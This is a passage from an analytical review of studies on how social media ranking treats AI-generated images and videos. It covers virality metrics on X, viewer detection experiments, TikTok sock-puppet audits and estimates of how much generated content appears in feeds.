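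Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month among images or among videos. They then computed a virality share:

virality share = a category's share of viral posts ÷ its share of all posts in the sample

AI-generated images scored 1.56 on average and AI-generated videos 1.25, while miscaptioned images and videos scored 0.91 and 0.97. AI-generated images were thus about 56% more common among the viral posts than among all the flagged images. The formula resembles the amplification ratio, but it does not measure the effect of ranking, because both shares come from the same ranked platform and there is no unranked feed for comparison.

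The sum also leans heavily on likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' sample, likes outnumbered reposts by about seven to one, so a post can enter the top 1% mostly on likes. To see what kind of engagement each category drew, Chrysidis and colleagues built a second measure. They took the logarithm of each count, expressed it as a distance from that month's average in standard deviations (z), and combined the results:

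engagement index = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

A post one standard deviation above average in likes and average in the rest scores −2. AI-generated posts had lower median scores than miscaptioned ones (real footage with a false caption), for both images and videos. People tended to like the generated posts and move on, whereas the miscaptioned ones provoked more argument and reposting. The index measures the mix of responses, not their number, so a generated post with a low score can still have more replies than a miscaptioned one.

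This mix affects how a weighted ranking would treat such posts. In X's August 2026 code, a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted repost twice as much. A post that gets likes but few replies would benefit less from those weights than its like count suggests. This is an inference about how the current type of ranker would treat the posts. The code came after nearly all of the data, and X may have ranked them differently at the time.

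Both studies of X include only posts that someone flagged, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones, so they had longer to collect likes before a correction could appear. If people don't report generated posts until many have seen them, the flagged ones will also be unusually popular. However, a generated image that fooled everyone would not be in the AI category. Neither study compares generated posts with accurate ones.

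### Whether viewers recognise generated video

Generated posts may not need to be mistaken for real ones to do well. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to rate posts, and it rated 76.8% of the AI-generated ones as having low believability, against 61.5% of the others. Posts with low believability received more likes and impressions than more plausible ones. The AI-generated posts were also about twice as likely to be entertainment. People can enjoy a picture without believing it, so a like doesn't show whether they thought it was real.

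Viewers often fail to recognise generated video even when they try. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips without sound and asked them to tell the two apart. Participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 79% of the clips a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those Google's Veo 3 had made from a text prompt.

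Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues took about 36% of the real clips for AI and recognised about 57% of the generated ones, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. These totals don't support the study's conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic. Real footage of nature was the exception, as viewers took more than half of it for AI.

*Sure Enough to Share* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in November 2025 with 973 US adults. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Veo 3, Midjourney or OpenAI's Sora 2. Viewers classified 62.5% of the clips correctly and mistook about 38% of the generated ones for human-made. On average, they overestimated their percentile rank at spotting AI by 12.8 points.

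After each clip, participants said how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends. Willingness to share was low, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. It was higher among people whose certainty exceeded their accuracy, by about a third of a point for each standard deviation of excess certainty. Private sharing would matter in a feed ranked like X's, where a predicted direct message has a weight of 5, about seven times that of a like.

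The more excess certainty viewers had, the more willing they were to share clips they judged human-made and the less willing they were to share clips they judged AI-generated. At least in this experiment, the viewers most likely to share a generated clip were therefore those who wrongly and confidently took it for real footage.

The finding is a correlation, though, and some people may pick high numbers on every scale. Asking people where a clip came from also makes them consider its origin, which most people scrolling through a feed never do. Labels have the same effect on the platform itself, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok. The recognition rates have probably dropped since 2025 as generators improved. Chrysidis and colleagues found a similar decline in detection software. One model detected 82% of AI images posted on X in early 2023 but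 62% of those posted in late 2025.

### Whether demand limits exposure

Research on misinformation gives the strongest reason to doubt that easier generation changes much. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that demand limits how much false content people consume. Misinformation was already easy to make and find before generative AI, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it. These people have the same access as others, but they are more partisan and distrust institutions more. Additional supply would spread further only if people wanted more misinformation than they could already find. New posts also have to compete for the same limited attention.

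Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for the overall effect to favor misinformation, because people consume so much more reliable news. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project's finding that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speeches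 and misleading edits, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. They argue that the bottleneck is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reached the same conclusion after reviewing the 2024 elections, even assuming, for the sake of argument, that people would use AI only to produce misinformation. They allow that generated content could matter more where little other information circulates. Elsewhere, they argue, most people get their news from a few sources they trust, which would lose their audience if rivals caught them using AI to mislead.

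Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that little evidence supported the predictions of disaster, and that little supports the claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Kapoor and Narayanan say their database of 78 known cases may have many gaps, and it can't include cases nobody noticed. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that creators' incentives and the social setting hold back deceptive deepfakes more than cost or distribution does. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carries legal and reputational risks, though anonymous pages have much less reputation to lose.

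The later evidence from X fits the sceptics' view on quality. Misleading AI-generated posts got 12% more impressions than other misleading posts, far less than a twentyfold change in appeal. Miscaptioned footage also remained much more common than generated footage through January 2026, although the number of notes about AI-generated media kept rising and often jumped after companies released new generators.

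The argument about supply is harder to apply to ranked feeds. It describes people who go looking for misinformation, while a recommender system shows people posts they never searched for. Demand still matters, since a ranker stops showing a post that nobody responds to. But nobody has to know the demand in advance, because the platform measures it by showing posts to trial audiences. Finite attention limits total viewing time, but it doesn't determine how much of that time generated posts will take from other posts.

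A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a political campaign that wants one fake video, but a mass producer would have to pay it for every post. The busiest TikTok account that AI Forensics tracked posted 374 times in a month. That many videos would cost about $75,000 at $200 each, but roughly $300 to $940 in total at the rates of commercial generators. At the lower price, producers can afford to test demand instead of guessing at it.

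## Experiments that test what ranking amplifies

Engagement counts reflect both a platform's choices and its viewers' tastes, and experiments can separate the two. Researchers either control how an account behaves and record what the platform recommends, or change what real people see and measure the effect on them. Most of this work concerns hobbies and politics, but it is relevant to generated posts because the same systems rank them.

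### How a sock-puppet audit works

A sock-puppet audit makes a set of accounts as alike as possible and varies one behaviour. In a typical design, researchers:

1. open several new accounts with the same age, country and type of device;
2. have some accounts watch every cooking video to the end, for example, while control accounts skip everything;
3. run both groups at the same time, because the supply of videos changes daily, and repeat the test with fresh accounts, because recommendations are partly random;
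4. classify every recommended video, usually with a language model whose labels they have checked against human judgement.

If cooking makes up 40% of the videos shown to the first group and 8% of those shown to the control accounts, which serve as the baseline, the amplification ratio is 5. The accounts differed only in what they watched, so that difference must have caused the gap.

The ratio doesn't show why the ranker responded so strongly. TikTok may predict long viewing times for cooking videos, or it may have more of them to offer. The audit also can't show how many real people behave like the accounts in it.

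Some audits compare two feeds of the same account. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), AI agents browsed both X's "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. Using the same account for both feeds avoids differences between accounts, but what an agent does in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

### How quickly TikTok follows an interest

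For *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026, EPJ Data Science), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 bots on TikTok in summer 2024. Each bot simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model classified each video as matching that interest or not, based on its description and hashtags. The bot liked a matching video, watched it again one to three times and followed its creator. It skipped all other videos after 5–10% of their length. Most bots watched about 3,000 videos over a week.

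TikTok began recommending many more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for the gaming bots, 93 for the bots with both interests and 140 for the food bots. Most feeds had shifted within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the week, matching videos made up 67.4% of the feed for gaming bots, 52.3% for food bots and 67.2% for bots with both interests.

The feeds did not keep narrowing. Baumann and colleagues modelled each feed as a chain in which the type of the next video depends only on the type of the current one. If *a* is the chance of a matching video after a non-matching one, and *b* the chance after a matching one, then:

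long-run share of matching videos = a ÷ (a + 1 − b)

For food, *a* was 0.497 and *b* was 0.56, which gives 0.497 ÷ 0.937, or about 53%. The same calculation gives about 68% for gaming. Because *a* and *b* are so close, the video a bot has just watched is a poor predictor of the next one, and the feed resembles a steady mixture with about a third or more outside the bot's interests. However, the model assumes constant rates, while the food bots' feeds moved between periods with more and fewer food videos.

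The bots that responded equally to gaming and food videos still received 49% gaming videos and only 18% food videos. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may hold viewers better, be more plentiful, or be easier for TikTok to recognise, but they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations hold.

Matching videos also had fewer likes than the others. Once TikTok has identified an interest, it apparently goes beyond its most popular videos to match it, which gives little-known accounts a chance to reach viewers.

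The weakest part of the study is its baseline. TikTok removed the bots that had no interests, so Baumann and colleagues lost their neutral control. As one substitute, they used the share of food videos in the gaming bots' feeds. In the first five gaming runs this share was between 2.3% and 3.6%, which would make the ratio for food between 15 and 23. But gaming videos filled more than half of those feeds, leaving less room for other videos, so the baseline is too low and the ratio too high.

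### Accounts with identical pasts

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, kept their neutral control and found a way to give several accounts the same history. TikTok's app reports which videos a person watches and for how long. The researchers recorded these reports from one account, altered them to appear to come from new accounts, and sent them to TikTok. To test the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos, then fetched the next 200 recommendations for the original and each clone without reporting any viewing. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

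In the main experiment, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos on it, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed and watched only those on the topic. The control account skipped everything.

| Topic | Share in the account that watched it | Share in the control account | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 30 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 25 |

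The ratios for betting and fitness are rough, since 1.5% is only three videos. But the table shows how much the ratio depends on how common a topic already is. TikTok gave cooking and betting the same share of the feed, but betting's ratio is six times as high because a new user would hardly ever see betting videos.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested ways to remove a topic from a feed. They cloned the accounts and had some clones skip every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then pressed "Not Interested", which users can reach only through the share menu or a long press. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button, which was not statistically different from its share in a feed with no history. Across 15 further runs on the three topics, "Not Interested"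 worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

Finally, some accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting them. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". Cooking videos returned most easily and betting videos least easily.

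According to the study's abstract, many feeds fill up with a topic again once accounts stop signalling disinterest. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because every account that stopped rejecting the topic also started watching it. No new account started watching at the same point for comparison, so the runs can't show whether TikTok had stored the old interest or inferred it again from the new viewing.

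### The 2024 election audit

The largest of the recent TikTok audits is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers opened 21 new accounts a week from late April to early November 2024. Eighteen were split evenly between Democratic and Republican accounts and between New York, Texas and Georgia. Each of these spent a day watching up to 400 videos aligned with its party, then six days scrolling through TikTok's recommendations. The other three, all in Georgia, skipped the day of partisan videos and served as controls.

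Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts, and the majority label was used. The accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the accounts that had watched Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, and most of that content attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, reports figures of 14.2% for anti-Democratic videos on Democratic accounts and 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts.

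The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew, since a ranker with no political leaning would also favour more popular videos. The team simulated 48 rankers by drawing random samples of videos, with each video's chance of selection proportional to its likes, comments, shares, plays, channel size or a combination of these, and with three ways of treating older videos. In the real recommendations, the Republican share exceeded the Democratic share by about 0.2. None of the simulated rankers produced a Republican lead close to that size, and most favoured Democratic videos.

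They also considered whether the skew arose because Democrats engage more with Republican videos than Republicans do with Democratic ones. They classified 200 comments from each political video. About 10% of the comments on Republican videos leaned Democratic, and about 13% of those on Democratic videos leaned Republican. The difference was not significant and was in the wrong direction to explain the skew.

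These tests make simple popularity an unlikely cause, but they cannot rule out engagement altogether. TikTok's ranker predicts what a particular viewer will do, while the public counts add up everyone's responses. Watch time, probably the most important signal, is not public. If people who like Democratic videos also watch attacks on Democrats to the end, perhaps in anger, the ranker would show them more attacks without preferring either party, even though most of these viewers would never comment.

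Incomplete data and differences between the training channels weaken the comparison further. Only 323 of the 567 runs met the team's standard, and a failure in late July and August lost weeks of data from Texas. The team matched the channels by followers and likes, but the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded to the style of the videos as well as to their politics.

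### Topics that TikTok does not follow

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts with US locations in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave each account a side on climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or US politics, and had it watch, like and bookmark matching videos for up to an hour a day. Most accounts did the same with any cooking video TikTok offered, so that the researchers could see which interest TikTok's recommendations favoured.

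When accounts started with equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a contested topic, cooking took over almost completely. Training them again on the contested topic after three days made little difference. Another group started with the contested topic alone. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic saw these totals:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
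| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

In the politics feeds, politics stayed prominent and cooking made up about a quarter of the posts. In feeds that started with other topics, cooking gradually replaced them. The supply of posts probably explains part of this difference, but the most popular hashtags on vaccines and on US politics have similar numbers of uses, so popularity alone cannot explain it. Perhaps TikTok limits the reach of subjects that attract misinformation. If so, a platform can limit a whole category of posts even when users keep engaging with it.

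Not all of the study's results show a Republican skew. Accounts that watched only one side's political videos got that side's videos, with no significant difference between left and right. Four accounts that watched both sides equally received mostly left-leaning videos. Over nine days, the balance moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from 1 (all right-leaning) to −1 (all left-leaning).

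Four accounts is a small sample, and the news in January 2026 may have favoured videos critical of the government. Pecher and colleagues also used TikTok's website, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used phones. Neither result shows how TikTok treats politics in general, and both may already be out of date.

Findings on YouTube are just as mixed. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an influential 2020 audit that followed chains of recommendations and found paths from fringe commentators to the far right. Pecher and colleagues describe a later audit of YouTube Shorts, which found that recommendations quickly moved away from two political subjects in Asia towards entertainment. Ibrahim's team found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's US recommendations in 2023.

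### Switching the ranking off for real people

X is the easiest platform on which to study real people because it lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In an early experiment with academics, Twitter kept about two million users on a chronological feed. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, the experiment found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

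For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues made the paired feed recordings that Efstratiou and colleagues later used, and also asked the 806 users about the posts. Ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users didn't necessarily prefer the political posts that ranking selected for them, which is evidence that predicted engagement can differ from what people want.

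Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts' advantage in the ranked feeds disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it had a verification badge and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or reposted it. So a ranker can favour one side because that side's accounts more often publish the kind of posts it promotes. The same could happen with generated posts.

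Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how ranking affects opinions by randomly assigning 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The ratios below come from about 268,500 posts per feed, and a post can count in more than one row.

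| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |

The drop in news is much larger than the gain for conservative posts, although the political skew has received more attention. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

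About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the study. Those the researchers switched to the ranked feed became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not change measurably, and neither did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other.

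For people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because ranking also changes whom people follow. Participants who moved to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't capture, such as wanting control.

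This asymmetry could explain the results from Meta. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with the company moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. In a companion experiment, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises, showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes either.

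Neither null result shows that ranking has no effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that years of recommendations may have shaped whom people follow, and a few months without ranking do not undo that. A chronological feed also contains posts that a user's friends saw through ranking and then shared.

Studies can also measure which posts get less exposure under ranking. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that tweets from early 2023 with no likes got 88% less exposure than the study's baseline, an amplification ratio of about 0.12. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a tweet that Twitter showed to few people had little chance of getting a like.

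### Reordering the feed

Researchers can also write their own ranker. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), built a browser extension that intercepts each batch of about 35 posts X sends to a user. Their server picks out the political posts, scores them for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, and reorders the batch before the user sees it. After ten days of seeing hostile or antidemocratic posts lower in the feed, users' affective polarisation fell by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

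In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025 they assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative moved compassionate and reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another inserted news from 95 credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 1.5 points, or 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' broader index.

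The effect is tiny, and polarisation was one of ten outcomes that the team had committed to testing. But all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. US affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues compare the effect to undoing two and a half years of that rise.

People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking did not already hold people's attention as well as a ranking could, since outside researchers were able to improve on it. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. There was no effect on well-being.

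The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. It also changed only individual users' feeds, so producers had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, producers would adapt, and those who use generators could do so within days. Experiments on individual users don't capture this response, though researchers try to model it with simulations.

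### Do bots behave enough like people?

Critics of sock-puppet audits object that nobody uses TikTok the way the bots do. Baumann and colleagues' bots liked, rewatched and followed the creator of every matching video for a week. Kaplan and colleagues' bots rejected one interest without taking up another. Real people skim, get bored and have several interests at once. The bots are also new users, so they provide little evidence about recommendations based on years of someone's activity. Platforms also try to detect bots. TikTok's stricter detection after 11 November 2024 ended Ibrahim and colleagues' data collection, and if a platform is more likely to catch some kinds of bot than others, results from the remaining bots will be biased.

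Kaplan and colleagues reply that they meant to isolate the effect of a signal, not to imitate people, and that they do not claim users will see effects of the same size. This is a good defence of the direction of a result, but the speed and share figures, which are the ones people quote, depend heavily on how narrowly focused the bots were.

Other researchers have tried to make bots more realistic. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an audit of YouTube that paired a bot that behaved like a real user with one that followed recommendations at random. The difference between the two estimates what the recommender adds to the user's own preferences. Pecher and colleagues had a language model read each video's transcript and decide whether a person with a given view would want to watch it. This makes the choices more plausible, but every simulated person still responds in the same way, by watching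 the whole video, liking it and bookmarking it.

Bot audits are more convincing when checked against data from real users. On X, two sock-puppet studies from 2025 found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning accounts, though one found only a slight effect, and the experiments with real users also found a right-leaning tilt. There is less real-user evidence for TikTok. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 US users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. That fits the audit, but people's memories of their feeds are unreliable, and users who dislike the other party may notice its videos more.

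None of these experiments, with bots or with people, varied whether a post was AI-generated. The TikTok audits sorted videos by subject and party, Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by politics and account type, and Stray and colleagues scored posts for qualities such as compassion and outrage. Generated posts must have appeared in many of these feeds, but a generated recipe video would have counted only as cooking. Researchers could use the cloning method to compare an account that watches generated recipes with a twin that watches human-made ones, but Kaplan and colleagues used it only to compare ways of accepting and rejecting a topic.

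## How much generated content feeds show

None of those experiments recorded how a post was made. Other researchers have counted the generated posts that platforms show, and their results range from about 3% of posts to 59%. Some of that gap reflects real differences between platforms, but much of it exists because one team counted videos in a new account's feed, another counted search results, and a third counted misleading posts on a handful of topics.

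### Two new accounts

The best-known counts come from Kapwing, the video-editing company that also estimated slop channels' earnings. For its *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, staff opened a new YouTube account and went through its first 500 Shorts. They judged 104 (21%) to be AI-generated and 165 (33%) to be "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often made with AI. The report's headline figure of "21-33%" of the feed for slop or brainrot combines these two separate measures, and Kapwing does not say how much they overlap.

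In May 2026 the company did the same on TikTok. According to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) were slop, including the first. One of the report's subheadings gives the share as "one in three", which doesn't match the count. Tubefilter's *Nearly 60% of videos recommended to new TikTok accounts are AI slop* (2026) refers to several new accounts, but Kapwing opened only one.

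TikTok chose each of the 500 videos partly in response to what the account had done with earlier ones, so the margin of error for 500 independent draws, about four points either way, doesn't apply to the 59% figure. Another new account might have seen far more slop or far less, and a single account can't show how much the figure varies between accounts.

Counting the videos may also have changed which ones the feed showed. Kapwing does not report how long its staff watched each video, and someone checking a clip for signs of AI generation will watch it longer than someone scrolling past. The bots that Baumann and colleagues ran had reshaped their feeds well before the 500th video.

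Kapwing's count also doesn't match its definition of slop. It defines slop as careless, low-quality generated content made to farm views or sway political opinion, but its staff counted any video with obvious AI visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. That test includes carefully made films with obvious AI visuals and misses careless fakes that look real. Kapwing also concluded that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube does, but the two counts were seven months apart, so growth in generated video everywhere may explain some of the difference.

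Kapwing sells video tools and gains publicity from a striking number. Its count may still be right, but nobody outside the company appears to have replicated it.

The company's other TikTok data make the 59% look unusual. Its staff also classified 10,742 videos featured on the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories, and no category had as high a share of slop as the new account's feed. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category, 35% in science and education, 33.8% in health and 33.5% in history, but less than 2% in fitness, music and fashion. TikTok may show new users an unusual amount of slop, people who post slop may use less popular hashtags, or this account may have been an outlier.

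### What children see

Kapwing's children's figure of 57.4% (1,147 of 2,000 videos) comes from TikTok hashtag pages. Kapwing introduces it as a share of the videos TikTok serves to children, but nobody observed a child's feed. The figure also depends heavily on which hashtags the staff chose. Of 100 videos under #cartoonkids, 97 were slop, compared with about one in ten under #babytok.

For a New York Times investigation, republished in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms Rachel, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by eye and used an AI detector as a further check.

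The article's most prominent figure, that more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, comes from one 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus". The article gives no rate for the whole sample. If a session covers about 45 Shorts, the margin of error on 40% is around 14 points either way, and the newspaper may have highlighted this session because its share was high. The investigation is good evidence that YouTube recommends many generated videos after children's programmes, but not of the average share.

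Academic researchers have collected larger samples without measuring how much of the content was generated. For an audit of unsafe content, Cingel, Vigil and colleagues analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram Reels, TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommended to children and teenagers. If they kept the videos, someone could classify each one as generated or not.

### Thirteen hashtags in three countries

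In June 2025, before the study of automated AI accounts, AI Forensics measured generated content in search results rather than feeds, because a feed shows more of it to people who engage with it and less to those who avoid it. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram from new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland. They searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #zelensky, #pope, #history, #health and translations of some of these, and examined the top 30 results for each search.

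Two people independently coded every post without seeing its description or any AI label. They disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and about 4% of later posts, and settled each case by discussion. On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) on 16 June contained generated images or video, as did 161 of 690 (23%) ten days later. Between a quarter and a third of these posts mixed generated and ordinary footage. On Instagram, the counts by country add up to 19 of 690 results, or just under 3%, although the study's text gives 4.9%.

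The share of generated posts varied widely by topic. On TikTok, it was 18% to 40% for #history and its translations, and 3% to 17% for #health. In one of the Polish searches about the pope, it was more than 50%. The Spanish figures for that topic were much lower, partly because #papa also returned posts about fathers.

Stanusch and colleagues chose some of the topics because generated images of them, such as the pope in a Balenciaga coat, had already gone viral. That probably raises the average, so a quarter is a fair estimate for these searches but not for TikTok as a whole.

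In the same study, people used TikTok's share function on generated posts about 1.15 times as often as on other posts, whether or not the generated posts carried a label. This would help a generated post rank higher in a feed that gives a high weight to predicted sharing, as X's does.

A post's position in the search results was not strongly related to whether it was generated. The coders examined only the top 30 results, so this may not mean that TikTok's search ranking treats generated and other posts alike. A ranking system that brought many generated posts into the top 30, and then mixed them evenly with the others, would produce the same pattern.

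### Why views matter

Generated content's share of posts can differ greatly from its share of views. Suppose half the posts on a platform are generated, and each generated post gets 100 views while each human post gets 900. Generated posts would then get only 10% of views. If the view counts were reversed, they would get 90%.

On real platforms most posts reach hardly anyone, so a simple random sample consists mainly of posts that almost nobody saw. The solution is to draw posts at random with a probability proportional to their views:

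chance of choosing a post = views of that post ÷ views of all posts

A video with a million views is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* used this method. The fact-checking organisation and its partners searched Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube for about 100 keywords per language in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The keywords covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The searches found about 3.3 million posts, nearly all from October 2025, with 18 billion views in total. A language model removed irrelevant posts, and the team sampled 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views.

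Fact-checkers then classified each post as false or misleading, credible, impossible to verify, abusive, or borderline. They also judged whether the misleading posts contained generated images or video. The table's last column multiplies the other two to estimate the share of exposure to these topics that consisted of generated misinformation.

| Platform | Misleading share of posts on these topics | Generated share of the misleading posts | Generated and misleading |
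|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The 24% for TikTok is the generated share of misleading posts, not of the whole feed. The sample covers only topics that the team picked because they attract misinformation, and half the keywords were either ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The sample excludes entertainment, including the toddlers and cute animals that filled TikTok's most-viewed automated accounts. The study doesn't show how many accurate posts were generated, because the fact-checkers recorded this only for misleading ones.

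Health was the most common subject, making up 57% of the generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. In one YouTube video, an invented "Dr. Isabela Navarro", in a white coat with fake diplomas, recommended honey to raise testosterone. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel posted only videos of the same avatar.

Science Feedback says its figures point to rapid growth, but it had not measured generated misinformation before, so it has no earlier figures to compare them with.

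Only 16.5% of the generated misinformation had a visible label. The report also lists 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and none elsewhere. These are probably each platform's contribution to the overall figure, since they add up to 16.7%. They can't be each platform's own labelling rate, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%.

### How many generated posts do counts miss?

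All these counts rely on people recognising generated content, and people make mistakes in both directions. If *p* is the true share of generated posts, *s* the share of generated posts that coders recognise, and *f* the share of human posts they wrongly call generated, then:

share the coders report = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, ordinary viewers recognised about 62% of generated clips and wrongly suspected about 37% of human ones. At these rates, viewers would report about 42% generated videos in a feed where the true share is 20%, and about 52% in a feed where it is 60%, so their counts would differ by only 10 percentage points when the true shares differ by 40.

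Trained coders surely do better, because they can replay a clip, listen to it and look at the account that posted it. Xue and colleagues removed the sound from their clips, partly because many of the generated ones had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. But none of the counts reports *s* or *f* for its own coders, which would require testing them on clips of known origin. The 4% disagreement between coders at AI Forensics doesn't measure accuracy, because two coders can both miss the same convincing fake.

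Kapwing and AI Forensics probably undercount, because both counted only content that was clearly generated. If Kapwing's staff recognised 80% of the generated videos and never mislabelled a human-made one, the true share in their TikTok feed would be about 74%. Detection errors also distort trends. Chrysidis and colleagues found that one detector's performance dropped from 82% to 62%. With that drop, the share of generated images in a feed would appear to fall from 25% to 19% even if it stayed at 30%.

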